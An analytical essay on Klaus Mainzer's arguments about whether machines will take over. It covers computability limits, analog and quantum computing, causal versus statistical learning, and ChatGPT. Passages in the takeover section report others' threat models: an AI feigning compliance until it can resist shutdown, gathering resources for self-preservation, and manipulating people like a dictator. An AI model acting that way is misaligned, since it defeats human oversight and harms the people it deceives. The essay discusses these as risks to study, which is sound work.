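# Klaus Mainzer on whether machines will take over

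## Mainzer's career, his books and his idea of intelligence

Klaus Mainzer (born 1947) is a German philosopher of science who trained in mathematics and physics. Since the early 1990s he has worked mainly on complex systems, computers and brains. His best-known book on artificial intelligence (AI) is *Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* (in English, *Artificial Intelligence – When do Machines take over?*). In answer to the title's question, Mainzer (2019) argues that even a superintelligence, meaning a machine intelligence that exceeds people in nearly every field, would have to obey the laws of logic, mathematics and physics. He also argues that people should work out what they want AI for, so that it proves itself as a service to society. He calls this *Technikgestaltung*, the deliberate shaping of technology towards chosen human purposes.

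### From Münster to the academy in Salzburg

Mainzer studied mathematics, physics and philosophy in Münster and took his doctorate there in 1973. His thesis dealt with constructive mathematics, whose adherents accept that a mathematical object exists only once they have a procedure for producing it. A proof that an object exists therefore contains such a procedure, which a computer can follow. Mainzer still works on this link and has co-edited volumes on it under the title *Proof and Computation*. According to *Klaus Mainzer*, a profile by the Technical University of Munich (TUM), his research has centred ever since on how far the world is predictable and computable.

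Mainzer became a professor in Konstanz in 1981, teaching the foundations and history of the exact sciences. In 1988 he moved to a chair of philosophy in Augsburg, where he founded an institute for interdisciplinary informatics. In 2008 he moved to TUM, where he directed the Carl von Linde Academy and set up the Munich Center for Technology in Society. TUM's *Prof. Dr. Klaus Mainzer* dates his retirement from the chair to April 2016, the year the AI book came out. He later took a senior professorship in Tübingen.

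Since 24 November 2020 he has also been president of the European Academy of Sciences and Arts, a learned society based in Salzburg. The academy's notice of his election, *EASA President and Vice-Presidents* (2020), also mentions a role that matters for his later writing, his seat on the steering group for AI standards in Germany. In March 2025 the members elected him for a further term beginning that November, the academy reported in *ELECTION of a new Presidium* (2025). *EASA President Klaus Mainzer elected as Honorary Member of the Moldovan Academy* (2026) still referred to him as president in April 2026. In late November 2026 the academy's website mentioned a re-election of the Presidium on 26 February 2026, without names, and had no news of a successor, so he almost certainly still holds the office.

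### A popular book with logic in it

The first edition of Mainzer's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2016) was a 239-page book for general readers in Springer's "Technology in Focus" series. The introduction describes a businessman who wakes to the voice of Susanne, his phone's assistant, which reminds him of an appointment in Frankfurt and of the exercise his doctor ordered. His watch shows his blood pressure. His car drives him to Frankfurt while he reads the paper, and the semiconductor plant there adjusts its production to customers' special orders. Mainzer says all of this is already technically feasible.

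The rest of the book is harder than its opening suggests. By the third chapter readers are working through formal logic and the programming languages PROLOG and LISP, because Mainzer thinks that nobody can judge the powers and limits of algorithms without knowing their foundations. The book then covers expert systems, language processing, algorithms modelled on evolution, neural networks, robots, and self-organising traffic and factories. Superintelligence comes only in the tenth chapter. This order roughly follows the history of the field. It also helps Mainzer's argument, because by the time he discusses machines that might take over, he has already set out the logical rules he expects them to obey.

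That sequence rests on a distinction that Mainzer draws in all his work on AI. Symbolic AI derives answers from explicit rules and logic. His example is resolution, a proof method that the logician J. A. Robinson proposed in 1965. To prove a conclusion, the program assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. Suppose A means "it is raining" and B means "the street is wet". The program is given "not A, or B", which says that if it is raining, the street is wet, and it is also given "A". To prove B, it assumes "not B". Together with the first statement, this yields "not A", which contradicts "A". The program has therefore proved that the street is wet by cancelling contradictory symbols, regardless of what they mean.

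Expert systems, which became prominent between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, applied this style of reasoning to professional knowledge. Their builders wrote down the textbook facts of a field such as medicine, added the rules of thumb that practitioners learn over years, and let a program draw conclusions. Mainzer says that an old family doctor who has known a household for generations brings background knowledge to a diagnosis that a young specialist fresh from university lacks, and that an expert system has no general background knowledge at all.

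Statistical learning, which Mainzer also calls subsymbolic AI, starts from data. In a neural network, many simple units pass numbers to one another over connections of different strengths, and training adjusts those strengths until the outputs fit the examples. What the network learns is spread across all the connections rather than written as explicit rules. A summary of Mainzer's *Limits of AI* by the European Academy of Sciences and Arts describes this approach as extremely successful but often opaque, and gives ChatGPT as the example of its success. Mainzer's interest in the issue predates such chatbots. In *Die Berechnung der Welt* (2014), which covers the path from the physicists' "world formula" to big data, he argued for the need for theory when some enthusiasts thought that enough data would make it unnecessary.

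Most of what Mainzer added to the second edition, whose preface dates from August 2018, also stems from the opacity of neural networks. In one new chapter he asks how safe AI is, starting from neural networks as black boxes. If a self-driving car causes an accident, or a medical program causes a wrong treatment, someone has to trace the cause before anyone can decide who is responsible. In the other new chapter, on responsibility, he goes from China's social scoring to a worldwide contest of value systems, in which he wants Europe to defend individual liberties as well as its industry. He also added a section on quantum computing. The English translation, *Artificial intelligence*, came out in October 2019, and Tsinghua University Press published a Chinese one in 2022.

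A third German edition appeared in 2026. The chapter list in TUM's entry for *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) shows separate chapters on cars and factories, whereas the second edition had a single chapter on infrastructure. His academy announced the new edition in August under its English title. According to the summary of Mainzer's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI now goes beyond optimising data statistically, and systems have begun to give explanations, make decisions, imitate the brain's energy efficiency and connect with quantum computers. This popular book now includes these themes from his more technical ones.

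Mainzer's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), which Springer classes as popular science, has found many readers. By 2024 the publisher had counted 257,000 online accesses to the second edition but only 49 citations. That gap is to be expected of a primer that people use to learn the field. Maksym Staskiv of Lviv Polytechnic, reviewing the English edition in *Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), presents it as an account of how AI formed and developed, and of why society is reluctant to integrate machines. The review leaves open whether the book's argument about superintelligence holds.

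### A definition without people in it

Much of that argument depends on what "intelligence" means. Mainzer rejects the traditional account of AI as the simulation of intelligent human thought and action. He objects that it explains nothing, because it leaves "intelligent human thought" undefined, and that it makes people the measure of intelligence, although evolution has also produced animals such as stick insects and wolves, which solve their problems in their own ways. He prefers to define intelligence by things that engineers can measure, much as Einstein is supposed to have said that time is what a clock measures.

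Mainzer's working definition, which he credits to his 2003 textbook *KI – Künstliche Intelligenz*, is that a system is intelligent if it can solve problems independently and efficiently. On this definition, intelligence is a matter of degree, which depends on how independent the system is, how complex the problem is, and how efficiently the system solves it.

A self-driving car's problem is to reach the destination its passenger has named. A car that only keeps its lane while the driver steers through junctions is less independent than one that makes the whole trip alone, and engineers have defined technical levels for this independence. City traffic is a more complex problem than an empty motorway. If two cars both arrive unaided, the one that uses less time or energy is more efficient. Mainzer also calls a factory intelligent if it takes in special orders online, reschedules its own machines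 and organises the delivery, because it solves a supply problem with little human help, even though no single machine oversees the whole process.

Mainzer's definition has advantages over the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which credits a machine with intelligence when an observer at a terminal cannot tell it from a person. In one of Turing's sample dialogues, the machine waits about thirty seconds before adding two five-digit numbers, which helps it pass as human. Under Mainzer's definition the pause would count against the machine, because a slower method is less efficient. His definition also does not require consciousness. He observes that computers overtook people in calculation speed and storage without being conscious, much as aircraft succeeded once engineers understood aerodynamics and stopped imitating birds. He can therefore discuss superintelligence as a matter of performance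 without a long argument about whether machines really think.

The definition also covers very simple systems. A thermostat keeps a room warm independently and fairly efficiently, so it too must be intelligent, to a very small degree. Mainzer could accept this, because he treats intelligence as a matter of degree. A harder difficulty is that he does not say how independence, the complexity of the problem and efficiency combine. Intelligence presumably rises with each of them, but Mainzer supplies no function that would turn them into one number. Two systems are then comparable only when one of them is at least as good as the other on all three. We therefore cannot use the definition to decide whether a factory that fills thousands of different orders under the supervision of a few engineers is more intelligent than a car that crosses one city entirely alone.

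Whether computers or brains are more efficient depends on the unit of measurement. Computers overtook the brain long ago in calculations per second, but the brain does far better on energy, as Mainzer stresses when he contrasts it with supercomputers, which use much more power. His examples also do not show how to measure the kind of independence that matters for the question in his title. The car independently reaches a goal that somebody else has set, whereas a machine that took over would set its own goals, which one could count as a very high degree of independence.

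### Order from many parts

The intelligent factory, in which no one part is in charge, comes from Mainzer's older interest in complexity theory. The theory deals with systems whose many parts interact to produce an order that none of them contains. In a laser, for example, atoms that would otherwise emit light at random emit it in step once the energy supply passes a threshold. Hermann Haken, the German physicist who built a general theory on such cases, is one of Mainzer's co-authors. *Thinking in Complexity* (1994), which went through five editions, extends the idea from matter to mind and society, and *Gehirn, Computer, Komplexität* (1997) uses it to compare brains with computers. On this view, a thought is a pattern across a great many nerve cells, none of which thinks on its own. Mainzer followed the same idea in later books. *Der kreative Zufall* (2007) examines the part chance plays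 in bringing about anything new, *Leben als Maschine?* (2010) moves from the biology of cells to robots, and *Information* (2016) deals with a concept that physics, biology and computer science share.

Mainzer and Leon Chua, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, argued that a collection of parts can organise itself only if at least some of the parts can amplify small signals by drawing on a source of energy. This condition is Chua's principle of local activity. They considered the usual explanation insufficient. It required that the parts react nonlinearly, so that effects are out of proportion to causes, and that the old state become unstable.

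For an electrical cell, Chua can state this exactly. Let the cell rest at a steady voltage and current, disturb it slightly, and call the small deviations δv(t) and δi(t). The energy that the disturbance has fed into the cell by time T is

E(T) = ∫₀ᵀ δv(t) · δi(t) dt.

If E(T) is zero or positive for every small disturbance and every T, the cell never gives back more signal energy than it has received, and it is locally passive. If some disturbance makes E(T) negative, the cell has given back more than it received, and it is locally active. The extra energy comes from a battery in a circuit, or from metabolism in a living cell. When all the cells and their connections are passive, disturbances die away and no pattern can grow.

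The most interesting cells are in a region Chua calls the "edge of chaos", where they are locally active yet stable when left alone. In 1974 the mathematician Stephen Smale described a model in which two chemical cells, each at rest by itself, begin to pulse when molecules can diffuse between them. This seems paradoxical, since diffusion normally evens things out. Chua's explanation is that each cell could amplify all along, and the coupling gave it something to amplify. However, the principle is of limited use for understanding intelligence. Local activity is necessary for complex patterns, but it is not enough to predict which patterns will arise or whether they will solve a problem.

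Chua also contributed the memristor to Mainzer's thinking. In 1971, circuit theory had an element for every relation between its basic quantities except the one between charge and magnetic flux, so Chua proposed this component as a fourth element beside the resistor, the capacitor and the inductor. The memristor obeys v = M(q) · i. It behaves like a resistor whose resistance M depends on q, the charge that has flowed through it so far. In the ideal case, it keeps its resistance when the current is switched off, which gives it a memory. In 2008 researchers at Hewlett-Packard reported a working device.

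A memristor's resistance depends on past signals, much as a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, grows stronger or weaker with use. Neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on nerve cells and their connections, combines memristors with locally active elements. An ordinary computer stores data in one place and calculates in another, and it spends much of its energy moving data between them. A grid of memristors calculates where the data is stored. Engineers apply voltages to the rows, each memristor passes a current equal to the voltage times its conductance, and the columns add up the currents. This produces the weighted sums that a neural network computes in every layer. Locally active elements can then act as nerve cells and fire a pulse when the sum is large enough.

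TUM lists a US National Science Foundation project on neuromorphic computer architecture, from 2012 to 2014, among Mainzer's research. Such hardware would appeal to him because it promises greater efficiency, the third degree in his definition of intelligence and one where brains still beat computers. It also relates to his theoretical interest in the computing power of analog machines, which work with continuous quantities instead of zeros and ones. *The Digital and the Real World* (2018) examines that contrast in mathematics and physics. Nearly all large AI systems of 2026 nonetheless run on conventional digital chips, partly because memristors vary from one device to the next and their stored values drift.

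These interests led to his two most recent large projects on AI, both from 2024. He edited the *Philosophisches Handbuch Künstliche Intelligenz*, which treats AI as a subject for philosophers. In *Artificial Intelligence of Neuromorphic Systems*, he argues for what he calls hybrid AI, which would combine digital computing with analog, quantum and brain-like hardware, and statistical learning with logic.

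## Whether machines will take over

Mainzer expects machines to become more intelligent than people. For *Computer, klüger als der Mensch?*, an article in *Psychologie Heute*, Lenzen (2016) asked Helge Ritter, a professor of neuroinformatics in Bielefeld, whether this would happen. Ritter expected it to, and compared the idea that evolution ends with us to the medieval belief that we are the centre of the world. Mainzer agreed and thought that everyone who knows the technology comes to the same conclusion.

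At the time, Mainzer was frightened more by algorithms that could predict human behaviour than by robots. A few years earlier he had supposed that such prediction would require somebody to solve a set of equations for the brain. By 2016 he thought the equations unnecessary, because big-data algorithms could find patterns in behaviour without them. A quantum physicist had told him that his behaviour was much easier to predict than that of an elementary particle. Mainzer urged people to take responsibility and keep such algorithms under control before the development backfired on them.

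Around 2018 he took the "pro" side in BASF's *Human and machine*, a feature that asked whether artificial superintelligence will outpace us. His example was poker, a game known for intuition, in which programs beat the experts without emotion or consciousness. Poker players decide with incomplete information, as people do in business and politics, and Mainzer expected similar algorithms to spread to both. He also thought that a government which knew from data exactly what each group believed could practise "perfect populism". He took the danger to democracy seriously and concluded that AI systems must remain our servants. This sort of takeover can happen without a machine that wants power, because it only requires people to hand over one decision after another.

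Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning in Edinburgh, argued the other side. He said that a program which masters a complex game can do only that one thing, and that the real danger is overrating stupid machines, for instance when doctors rely too heavily on an AI diagnosis. His point about narrowness no longer holds now that there are general-purpose language models. His warning about misplaced trust still does, and it fits Mainzer's worry rather well.

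Mainzer gives no date for a machine takeover. In his book, he attributes to Silicon Valley the belief that one can predict the singularity, the supposed moment after which machines improve themselves without needing people. According to Hanel (2016), in *Artificial intelligence and neurorobotics*, he considers it possible that the decisive leap will come from a neuromorphic computer, which would combine the speed of machines with the brain's evolved efficiency. Mainzer (2024) wrote in *Rationalität durch Künstliche Intelligenz?*, the abstract of a lecture, that human intelligence and rationality seem increasingly replaceable.

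### Whether such a machine would be conscious

This forecast does not depend on machines being conscious, since Mainzer measures intelligence by performance. His book discusses emotions and consciousness in the chapter on neural networks, right after the learning algorithms, which fits his older view that a thought is a pattern across many nerve cells. If consciousness is also such a pattern, it could in principle exist outside living tissue, and hardware modelled on the brain is the most likely place for an artificial version.

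In the discussion paper *Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken*, Mannino, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and colleagues (2015) reported a fairly solid consensus among experts that machines could be conscious, at least if they were neuromorphic (brain-like). By Metzinger's criteria, a conscious machine could suffer only if it also had a model of itself, registered in that model that its preferences were being thwarted, and could not experience the model as a mere model. The paper recommends that ethics committees oversee research on self-improving, brain-like systems that are likely to meet these criteria, much as they oversee animal experiments. The proposal would cover the machines Mainzer hopes for, since he favors brain-like hardware for its efficiency.

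### What no program can decide

Mainzer bases his main argument about superintelligence on logic. An essential insight of his book, he writes in the preface, is that supercomputers, however fast, change nothing about the logical and mathematical foundations that human intelligence has proved. The most relevant of these foundations predates the electronic computer.

In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of instructions. In *Grenzen der KI*, Mainzer (2025) uses this Turing machine to define digital algorithms. According to Church's thesis, a Turing machine can simulate every such algorithm. So a phone and a supercomputer can in principle solve the same problems, though they differ in speed and memory. Any limit on what Turing machines can compute also applies to a superintelligence that runs on digital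 hardware.

The best-known limit concerns programs that never stop. Take a program that searches the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops exactly if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false. A general method for telling which programs stop would therefore settle a great deal of mathematics. The halting problem asks for such a method, and a short proof shows that there is none:

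1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program P and any input x and always answers correctly whether P stops on x.
2. Build a program D that takes the text of a program P and asks H whether P stops when its input is its own text. If H answers "it stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "it runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If D stops, then H has answered "it stops", and so D loops for ever. If D runs for ever, then H has said so, and D stops.

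Either way we have a contradiction. Apart from H, D contains nothing that a beginner could not program, so H cannot exist.

Mainzer argues slightly differently, using numbers that no program can compute. He numbers all the programs that print digits, then constructs a new number digit by digit. To find its nth digit, he uses H to check whether program n ever prints an nth digit. If it does, he waits for that digit, then writes 2 if it is a 1 and writes 1 if it is anything else. If it does not, he writes 1. The new number differs from every number that a program can print, but a program that used H could print it, so H cannot exist.

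Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem follows from the same result. Suppose a formal system, whose proofs a computer can check, proved every true statement about whole numbers and no false one. If we code programs as numbers, "Program P stops on input x" becomes a statement about whole numbers. A computer could then run through all possible proofs in order of length until it found either a proof that P stops or a proof that P does not. One of the two statements is true, so the search would end, and its answer would be right because the system proves nothing false. The search would then be the program H, which cannot exist, so any such system that proves no falsehoods must leave some truths unproved. Gödel proved his theorem in 1931, five years before Turing's paper, using a statement that in effect means that it cannot itself be proved.

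### Superior without being all-knowing

The proof rules out a machine that answers every question of a certain kind, but to take over, a machine would only have to be better than people at the things that bring power. Karl von Wendt, a novelist with a doctorate in AI, describes such a machine in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024), an interview with Reinhard Heil. It cannot fry an egg, but it plans far ahead and is superhumanly good at manipulating people. It could get them to do what it needs, as a dictator does, even though the halting problem is unsolvable.

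The theorem would give people an advantage over machines only if people were exempt from it. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that they are, because a mathematician can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true while the system cannot prove it. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by assuming that the system is free of contradictions. A machine can also prove that the statement is true if the system is free of contradictions, and nobody knows whether a system as complicated as a human mind is. Mainzer points out that people rely heavily, in daily life and in research, on background knowledge that they cannot decide or prove. He compares this to Turing's "oracle machine", which consults an outside source for answers it could not work out. People manage quite well without deciding everything, and there is no reason why a machine should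 not do the same.

Mainzer also appeals to physics, but the physical limits on computation are far above what the brain does. Ritter calculated for Lenzen that the fastest computer of the day, a Chinese machine, could do about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or one and a half million for each of the brain's roughly 20 billion nerve cells. That machine needed as much electricity as a small town, whereas the brain runs on 20 watts. But this gap is due to engineering, not a law of nature. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Common estimates put the brain's synaptic signals at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ a second, so the laws of physics allow a machine that does millions of times more on the same power.

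The halting problem can also be used to argue that people could not stay in control. According to the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, an international team used computability theory to argue that nobody could in principle control a superintelligent AI. Such an argument starts with any program P and constructs a new one that first runs P and then, if P stops, harms people. A procedure that could tell for every program whether it will do harm would also tell us whether P stops, and no procedure can do that for every P. This argument has the same weakness as the one it reverses, because it concerns all possible programs, while engineers can restrict themselves to programs whose behaviour they can prove.

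Mainzer concludes that we need basic research across disciplines so that the algorithms do not get out of hand. He does not conclude from the limits of logic that a takeover is impossible, and the objections do not refute his more modest conclusion. But the theorem is no reason to stop fearing a machine that is merely much cleverer than we are.

### Would analog or quantum computers escape the limit?

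Mainzer does not treat the Turing limit as final, and in his 2025 chapter he argues that computers working with continuous quantities can avoid some of the limits of digital ones. A digital computer works with only finitely many digits of a number like π. Penrose objected that it may therefore be unable to decide in finite time whether two infinite decimals are equal, because however many digits match, the next pair may differ.

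Mainzer's most striking evidence comes from neural networks. In 1956 Stephen Kleene proved that simple networks with whole-number weights recognise only the patterns that can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. A network that has fractional weights and feeds its outputs back into itself can compute anything a Turing machine can. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1994 that the same kind of network with real-number weights can compute more than a Turing machine.

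A real number has infinitely many digits, so a network could have a weight whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program stops and 0 if it does not. By shifting the digits along and reading the nth one, the network could determine whether the nth program stops, which no Turing machine can do for every n. But the network would not have worked anything out, because all the answers were in the weight from the start. The logician Martin Davis made this objection in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), arguing that uncomputable results are no surprise if you put uncomputable numbers in. Nobody has a method for finding such a weight, either.

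Nobody could build the network, either. To read n binary digits, it needs a weight that is precise to about n digits. An analog component accurate to one part in a million supplies about twenty digits, enough to hold the answers for twenty programs, which could just as well be written on paper. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that under common kinds of noise such networks recognise no more than finite automata do, which is also the limit of Kleene's whole-number networks.

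Mainzer also cites a contrast between Gödel, who showed that some sets of whole numbers are undecidable, and Alfred Tarski, who proved in 1951 that every set definable over the real numbers is decidable. Tarski's procedure works on formulas, which are finite strings of symbols, and runs on a digital computer, so his result does not show an advantage for analog machines. Given the question of whether some real x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0, the procedure eliminates x and returns the condition b² − 4c ≥ 0. It works because its language, which has only addition, multiplication and order, is too weak to define the set of whole numbers within the reals. Adding the sine function, whose zeros are evenly spaced, makes the whole numbers definable and brings back undecidability.

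The more practical case is medical imaging, where a scanner must work back from its measurements to the organ that produced them. Mainzer says that some of these "inverse problems" are beyond digital computation but solvable on an idealised machine that handles real numbers exactly. The digital limit rules out a method that achieves any requested accuracy in every case. Hospitals still reconstruct such images digitally every day, because doctors need only a good picture. The idealised machine would also have its own halting problem, by the same three steps as above. This supports Mainzer's general claim in a way, because whatever a superintelligence runs on, it will be unable to decide some questions about machines of its own kind.

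Quantum computers can speed up some tasks, such as factoring large numbers, which Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm does in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the numbers' length. Mainzer says that quantum mechanics makes some problems solvable in polynomial time that a classical machine cannot solve that fast. For factoring, that goes too far, since nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible. Quantum computers also cannot decide the halting problem, or anything else that a Turing machine cannot decide, because a Turing machine can in principle simulate them. The state of n quantum bits is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, which an ordinary computer can update step by step to any accuracy it needs. The simulation quickly becomes hopeless in practice, since the list has about 10¹⁵ entries for 50 quantum bits and, for 300, more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

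### Mainzer among other German-language voices

In 2015 Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, rejected the forecast that Mainzer and Ritter share. He told Computerwoche that the idea of AI becoming independent and threatening humanity was science fiction, and that the real risks were software faults, cyberattacks and criminal misuse. One of his reasons was that AI had hardly any chance with problems dominated by uncertainty and vagueness. Mainzer's poker example is evidence against that, and researchers had already solved one two-player variant of poker by the time Wahlster spoke.

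Mannino, Metzinger and colleagues rejected the label "science fiction" even on conservative assumptions, because they thought the chance of human-level AI within the century was not negligible. Mainzer demands that AI remain our servant, and they disagree with him about what that requires. They see the danger in a machine's goals, which people do not know how to specify safely. In their view, almost any goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, and a superintelligence that expected people to shut it down would behave as they wished until it could prevent them. I. J. Good's old idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine repeatedly improves itself, makes the problem more urgent because there may be no second attempt to solve it.

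Von Wendt differs from Mainzer on timing and on the remedy. He fears that the critical phase could begin before the end of this decade. He told Heil that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought in 2022 that human-level AI was 20 to 50 years away, but a year later thought it was only five to 20. Mainzer wants to shape the technology, including general systems, but von Wendt would forgo general AI until people understand how to control it. He thinks specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could solve almost all our scientific and social problems without the risk.

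The neuroscientist and computer scientist Christoph von der Malsburg is closer to Mainzer in his hopes for brain-like machines. In a September 2026 interview with hpd, *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen*, he said that deep learning lacks abstraction and fixed goals, and that only a fundamental change of approach would supply them. Unlike Mainzer, he takes some comfort from the prospect of a fully intelligent AI, arguing that it would see that it depends on a world economy run by people and so would not destroy them on purpose.

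That gives a machine a reason to keep people working, at least until it can replace them, but not to leave them in charge. Von der Malsburg also advises against giving AI a will to survive, which is sensible but may not be enough. If Mannino and colleagues are right, a capable planner could develop a similar drive from almost any other goal, even if nobody built it in.

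## What statistical learning can and cannot do

The halting problem limits every digital machine. Mainzer's other argument about limits applies to statistical learning, the method behind neural networks and chatbots. He makes it in *Grenzen der KI* (2022), a short book he wrote with Reinhard Kahle of the University of Tübingen, and again in his 2025 chapter of the same name. This argument is easier to test than the one from the halting problem, because AI has changed a great deal since the book appeared.

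### Learning without causes

In statistical learning, as Mainzer describes it, an algorithm receives a finite list of observations (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x might be the drug a patient took, and each y what happened next. The theory assumes that the same random process, with some probability distribution P(X, Y), produced each pair independently. The algorithm uses the list to estimate features of P, such as how likely someone who took a given drug is to recover. More data bring the estimate closer to P. But such data can reveal nothing beyond P, which describes only how often things occur together.

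Mainzer concludes that statistical learning without causal knowledge of the field is "blind", however much data and computing power it has. In cancer research, that knowledge would include the laws of biochemistry and cell growth. He argues that if data were enough, we could already solve the world's problems with statistics.

Mainzer traces the dispute back to the eighteenth century. David Hume held that all knowledge rests on sense impressions, which the mind associates out of habit. After enough storms, for example, we expect thunder when we see lightning. On Mainzer's reading, Hume recognizes no causal laws beyond such associations. Immanuel Kant replied that reason can propose causal laws as hypotheses and test them by experiment, and that physics became a science when Galileo began to work this way.

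Lightning is a good example because the flash and the thunder go together in every storm, yet the flash does not cause the thunder. An electric discharge causes both by heating the air until it glows and expands with a bang, which we would not learn by watching more storms from the window. Mainzer's reading of Kant is rather modern. The historical Kant thought it certain before any experiment that every event has a cause, and left only the particular laws, which are the ones that matter for AI, to be found by experience.

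Mainzer then distinguishes causal inference from causal learning. Causal inference uses a model of causes and effects to predict what the data should look like, including what would happen if somebody intervened. Causal learning uses observations and experiments to build the model, but it also needs assumptions about laws and structure that the observations do not supply.

A well-known medical example, which is not Mainzer's own, shows why. In 1986 a group of British doctors published success rates for treatments of kidney stones. Two of the treatments compare as follows:

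| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A does better than treatment B with both small and large stones, but B does better overall. This is because the doctors mostly gave A to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, and B to patients with small ones.

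That suggests we should trust the separate rows. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. If everybody had received A, we would expect a success rate of about 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%. The same calculation for B gives 77.9%, so A is better. This is causal inference in Mainzer's sense, and it depends on a model in which only stone size affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

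Suppose the numbers were the same, but the doctors had tossed a coin to choose the treatment, and the rows showed whether the patient caught an infection afterwards, with the uninfected in the first row and the infected in the second. Then A would have led to infection in 263 of 350 patients and B in only 80. These infections are part of A's effect, so it would be wrong to compare the treatments separately among infected and uninfected patients. The totals now give the right answer, which is that B is better.

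The same numbers therefore support opposite choices of treatment. An algorithm given the numbers without information about what the rows mean has no basis for choosing, and a million times as many patients in the same proportions would not help. A doctor can choose because they know the stone was already that size before treatment.

"Blind" is still a little too strong. An insurer who knows only that a patient had treatment B can put the chance of success at 83% without knowing why, as long as doctors keep choosing treatments as before. Correlations can also provide evidence about the direction of causes. Suppose rain and a cleaning lorry both make a street wet, and the lorry's timetable doesn't depend on the weather. Across all days, rain and lorry are uncorrelated. On days when the street is wet, they are negatively correlated, because if it hasn't rained, the lorry probably wet the street.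 An algorithm can conclude from this pattern that the wet street causes neither the rain nor the lorry, provided that no influences happen to cancel out exactly. This is one of the structural assumptions that Mainzer says causal learning needs.

Chatbots raise a different difficulty for his argument, because they learn from text. A table of patients contains only counts, but a medical library also contains reports of experiments and explanations of what causes what. A language model can acquire causal knowledge from these by purely statistical means and, given the words "stone size", apply it to the table. This is consistent with Mainzer's thesis, because such a model has causal knowledge. But it also means that a system that learned statistically need not reason badly about causes.

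### ChatGPT as Mainzer saw it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In his chapter, Mainzer credits it with going beyond expert systems, which lacked general background knowledge. He says that by learning from news, books, online forums and other material, it simulates much of our background knowledge and intuition, well enough to pass the Turing test in many fields. But he still considers it a "stochastic machine", which recombines patterns in its data by the same methods that recognise faces in photographs.

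According to Mainzer, ChatGPT cannot do even the simplest mathematics. Its grasp of numbers is limited to what it can extract from its training texts. It might reproduce the definition of a prime number, a number divisible only by itself and one, if that definition appears in the texts, but it could not use the definition to decide whether a given number is prime. He writes that logical and causal thinking are foreign to it. He also denies that it can write computer programs, and says that it guesses its way through stored fragments and imitates them, though at an astonishingly high level.

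These statements describe the early chatbot. Rathgeber, Maier and Lesch, in *Vorwort*, the foreword to the volume with Mainzer's chapter, trace the book to a Munich conference held from 29 to 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT was notoriously bad at longer sums then, but Mainzer still exaggerated, because it could add small numbers and often wrote short programs that ran. Rathgeber, Maier and Lesch also report an academic consensus that AI so far only simulates mental abilities. But for some abilities, simulating the ability well enough is the same as having it. For example, a program that imitates a test for primes and always gives the right answer does test for primes.

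ChatGPT's success shows, Mainzer argues, that our conversations and cultural life also rest largely on reproducing and recombining patterns, and that machines can take over much of this. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's term "language games" for uses of language that follow certain rules, and says that originality is often a small variation on a familiar game. He includes the humanities, the social sciences and especially journalism in this criticism. He says people in these fields will have to become more demanding if they do not want machines to replace them.

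Mainzer's point that people often produce something original by varying what they know is refreshing, but it weakens his case against the chatbot. If people can be original this way, the fact that a machine recombines existing material does not show that it can't be. The logical proof methods Mainzer admires also recombine symbols according to rules, so the important question is whether somebody or something checks the results.

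Mainzer has repeatedly discussed what remains special about people. TUM Emeriti of Excellence's *Prof. Klaus Mainzer* (2023) announced a lecture in which he would compare AI with human creativity in art, literature and science. According to acatech's *TechTalk 28/4* (2025), he said at a public discussion in Munich in March 2025 that AI so far lacked emotions, imagination and bodily sensations, which he counts as essential to human creativity. He added that people still decide what an AI "thinks", because its answers are based on data a programmer has fed into it. He is more positive about AI in a 2025 abstract of a lecture for the Bavarian Academy of Fine Arts. He writes there that people have regarded art as the free unfolding of human creativity since ancient times, and that artists can and will use AI but should know its possibilities and limits.

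Emotions and a body surely affect why people make art and what it means to them, but that doesn't settle whether a machine needs them to make something new. Mathematics is a good place to look for an answer, because there one can tell whether a result is both new and correct. The remark about data doesn't show that machines can't make something new, since pupils have thoughts their teachers never had, even though the teachers choose what they read.

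### What AI can do in 2026

Computers could test whether a number is prime long before chatbots existed. According to WKO's *Was kann und was soll Künstliche Intelligenz*, the Austrian computer pioneer Heinz Zemanek used his early machine, the Mailüfterl, to show that 5,073,548,261 is prime. The simplest method is to try dividing by every prime up to the number's square root, here a little over 71,000, which takes about 7,000 divisions. Current chatbots can routinely answer the question by writing this program in a few lines and running it, even if their neural networks would get the divisions wrong on their own.

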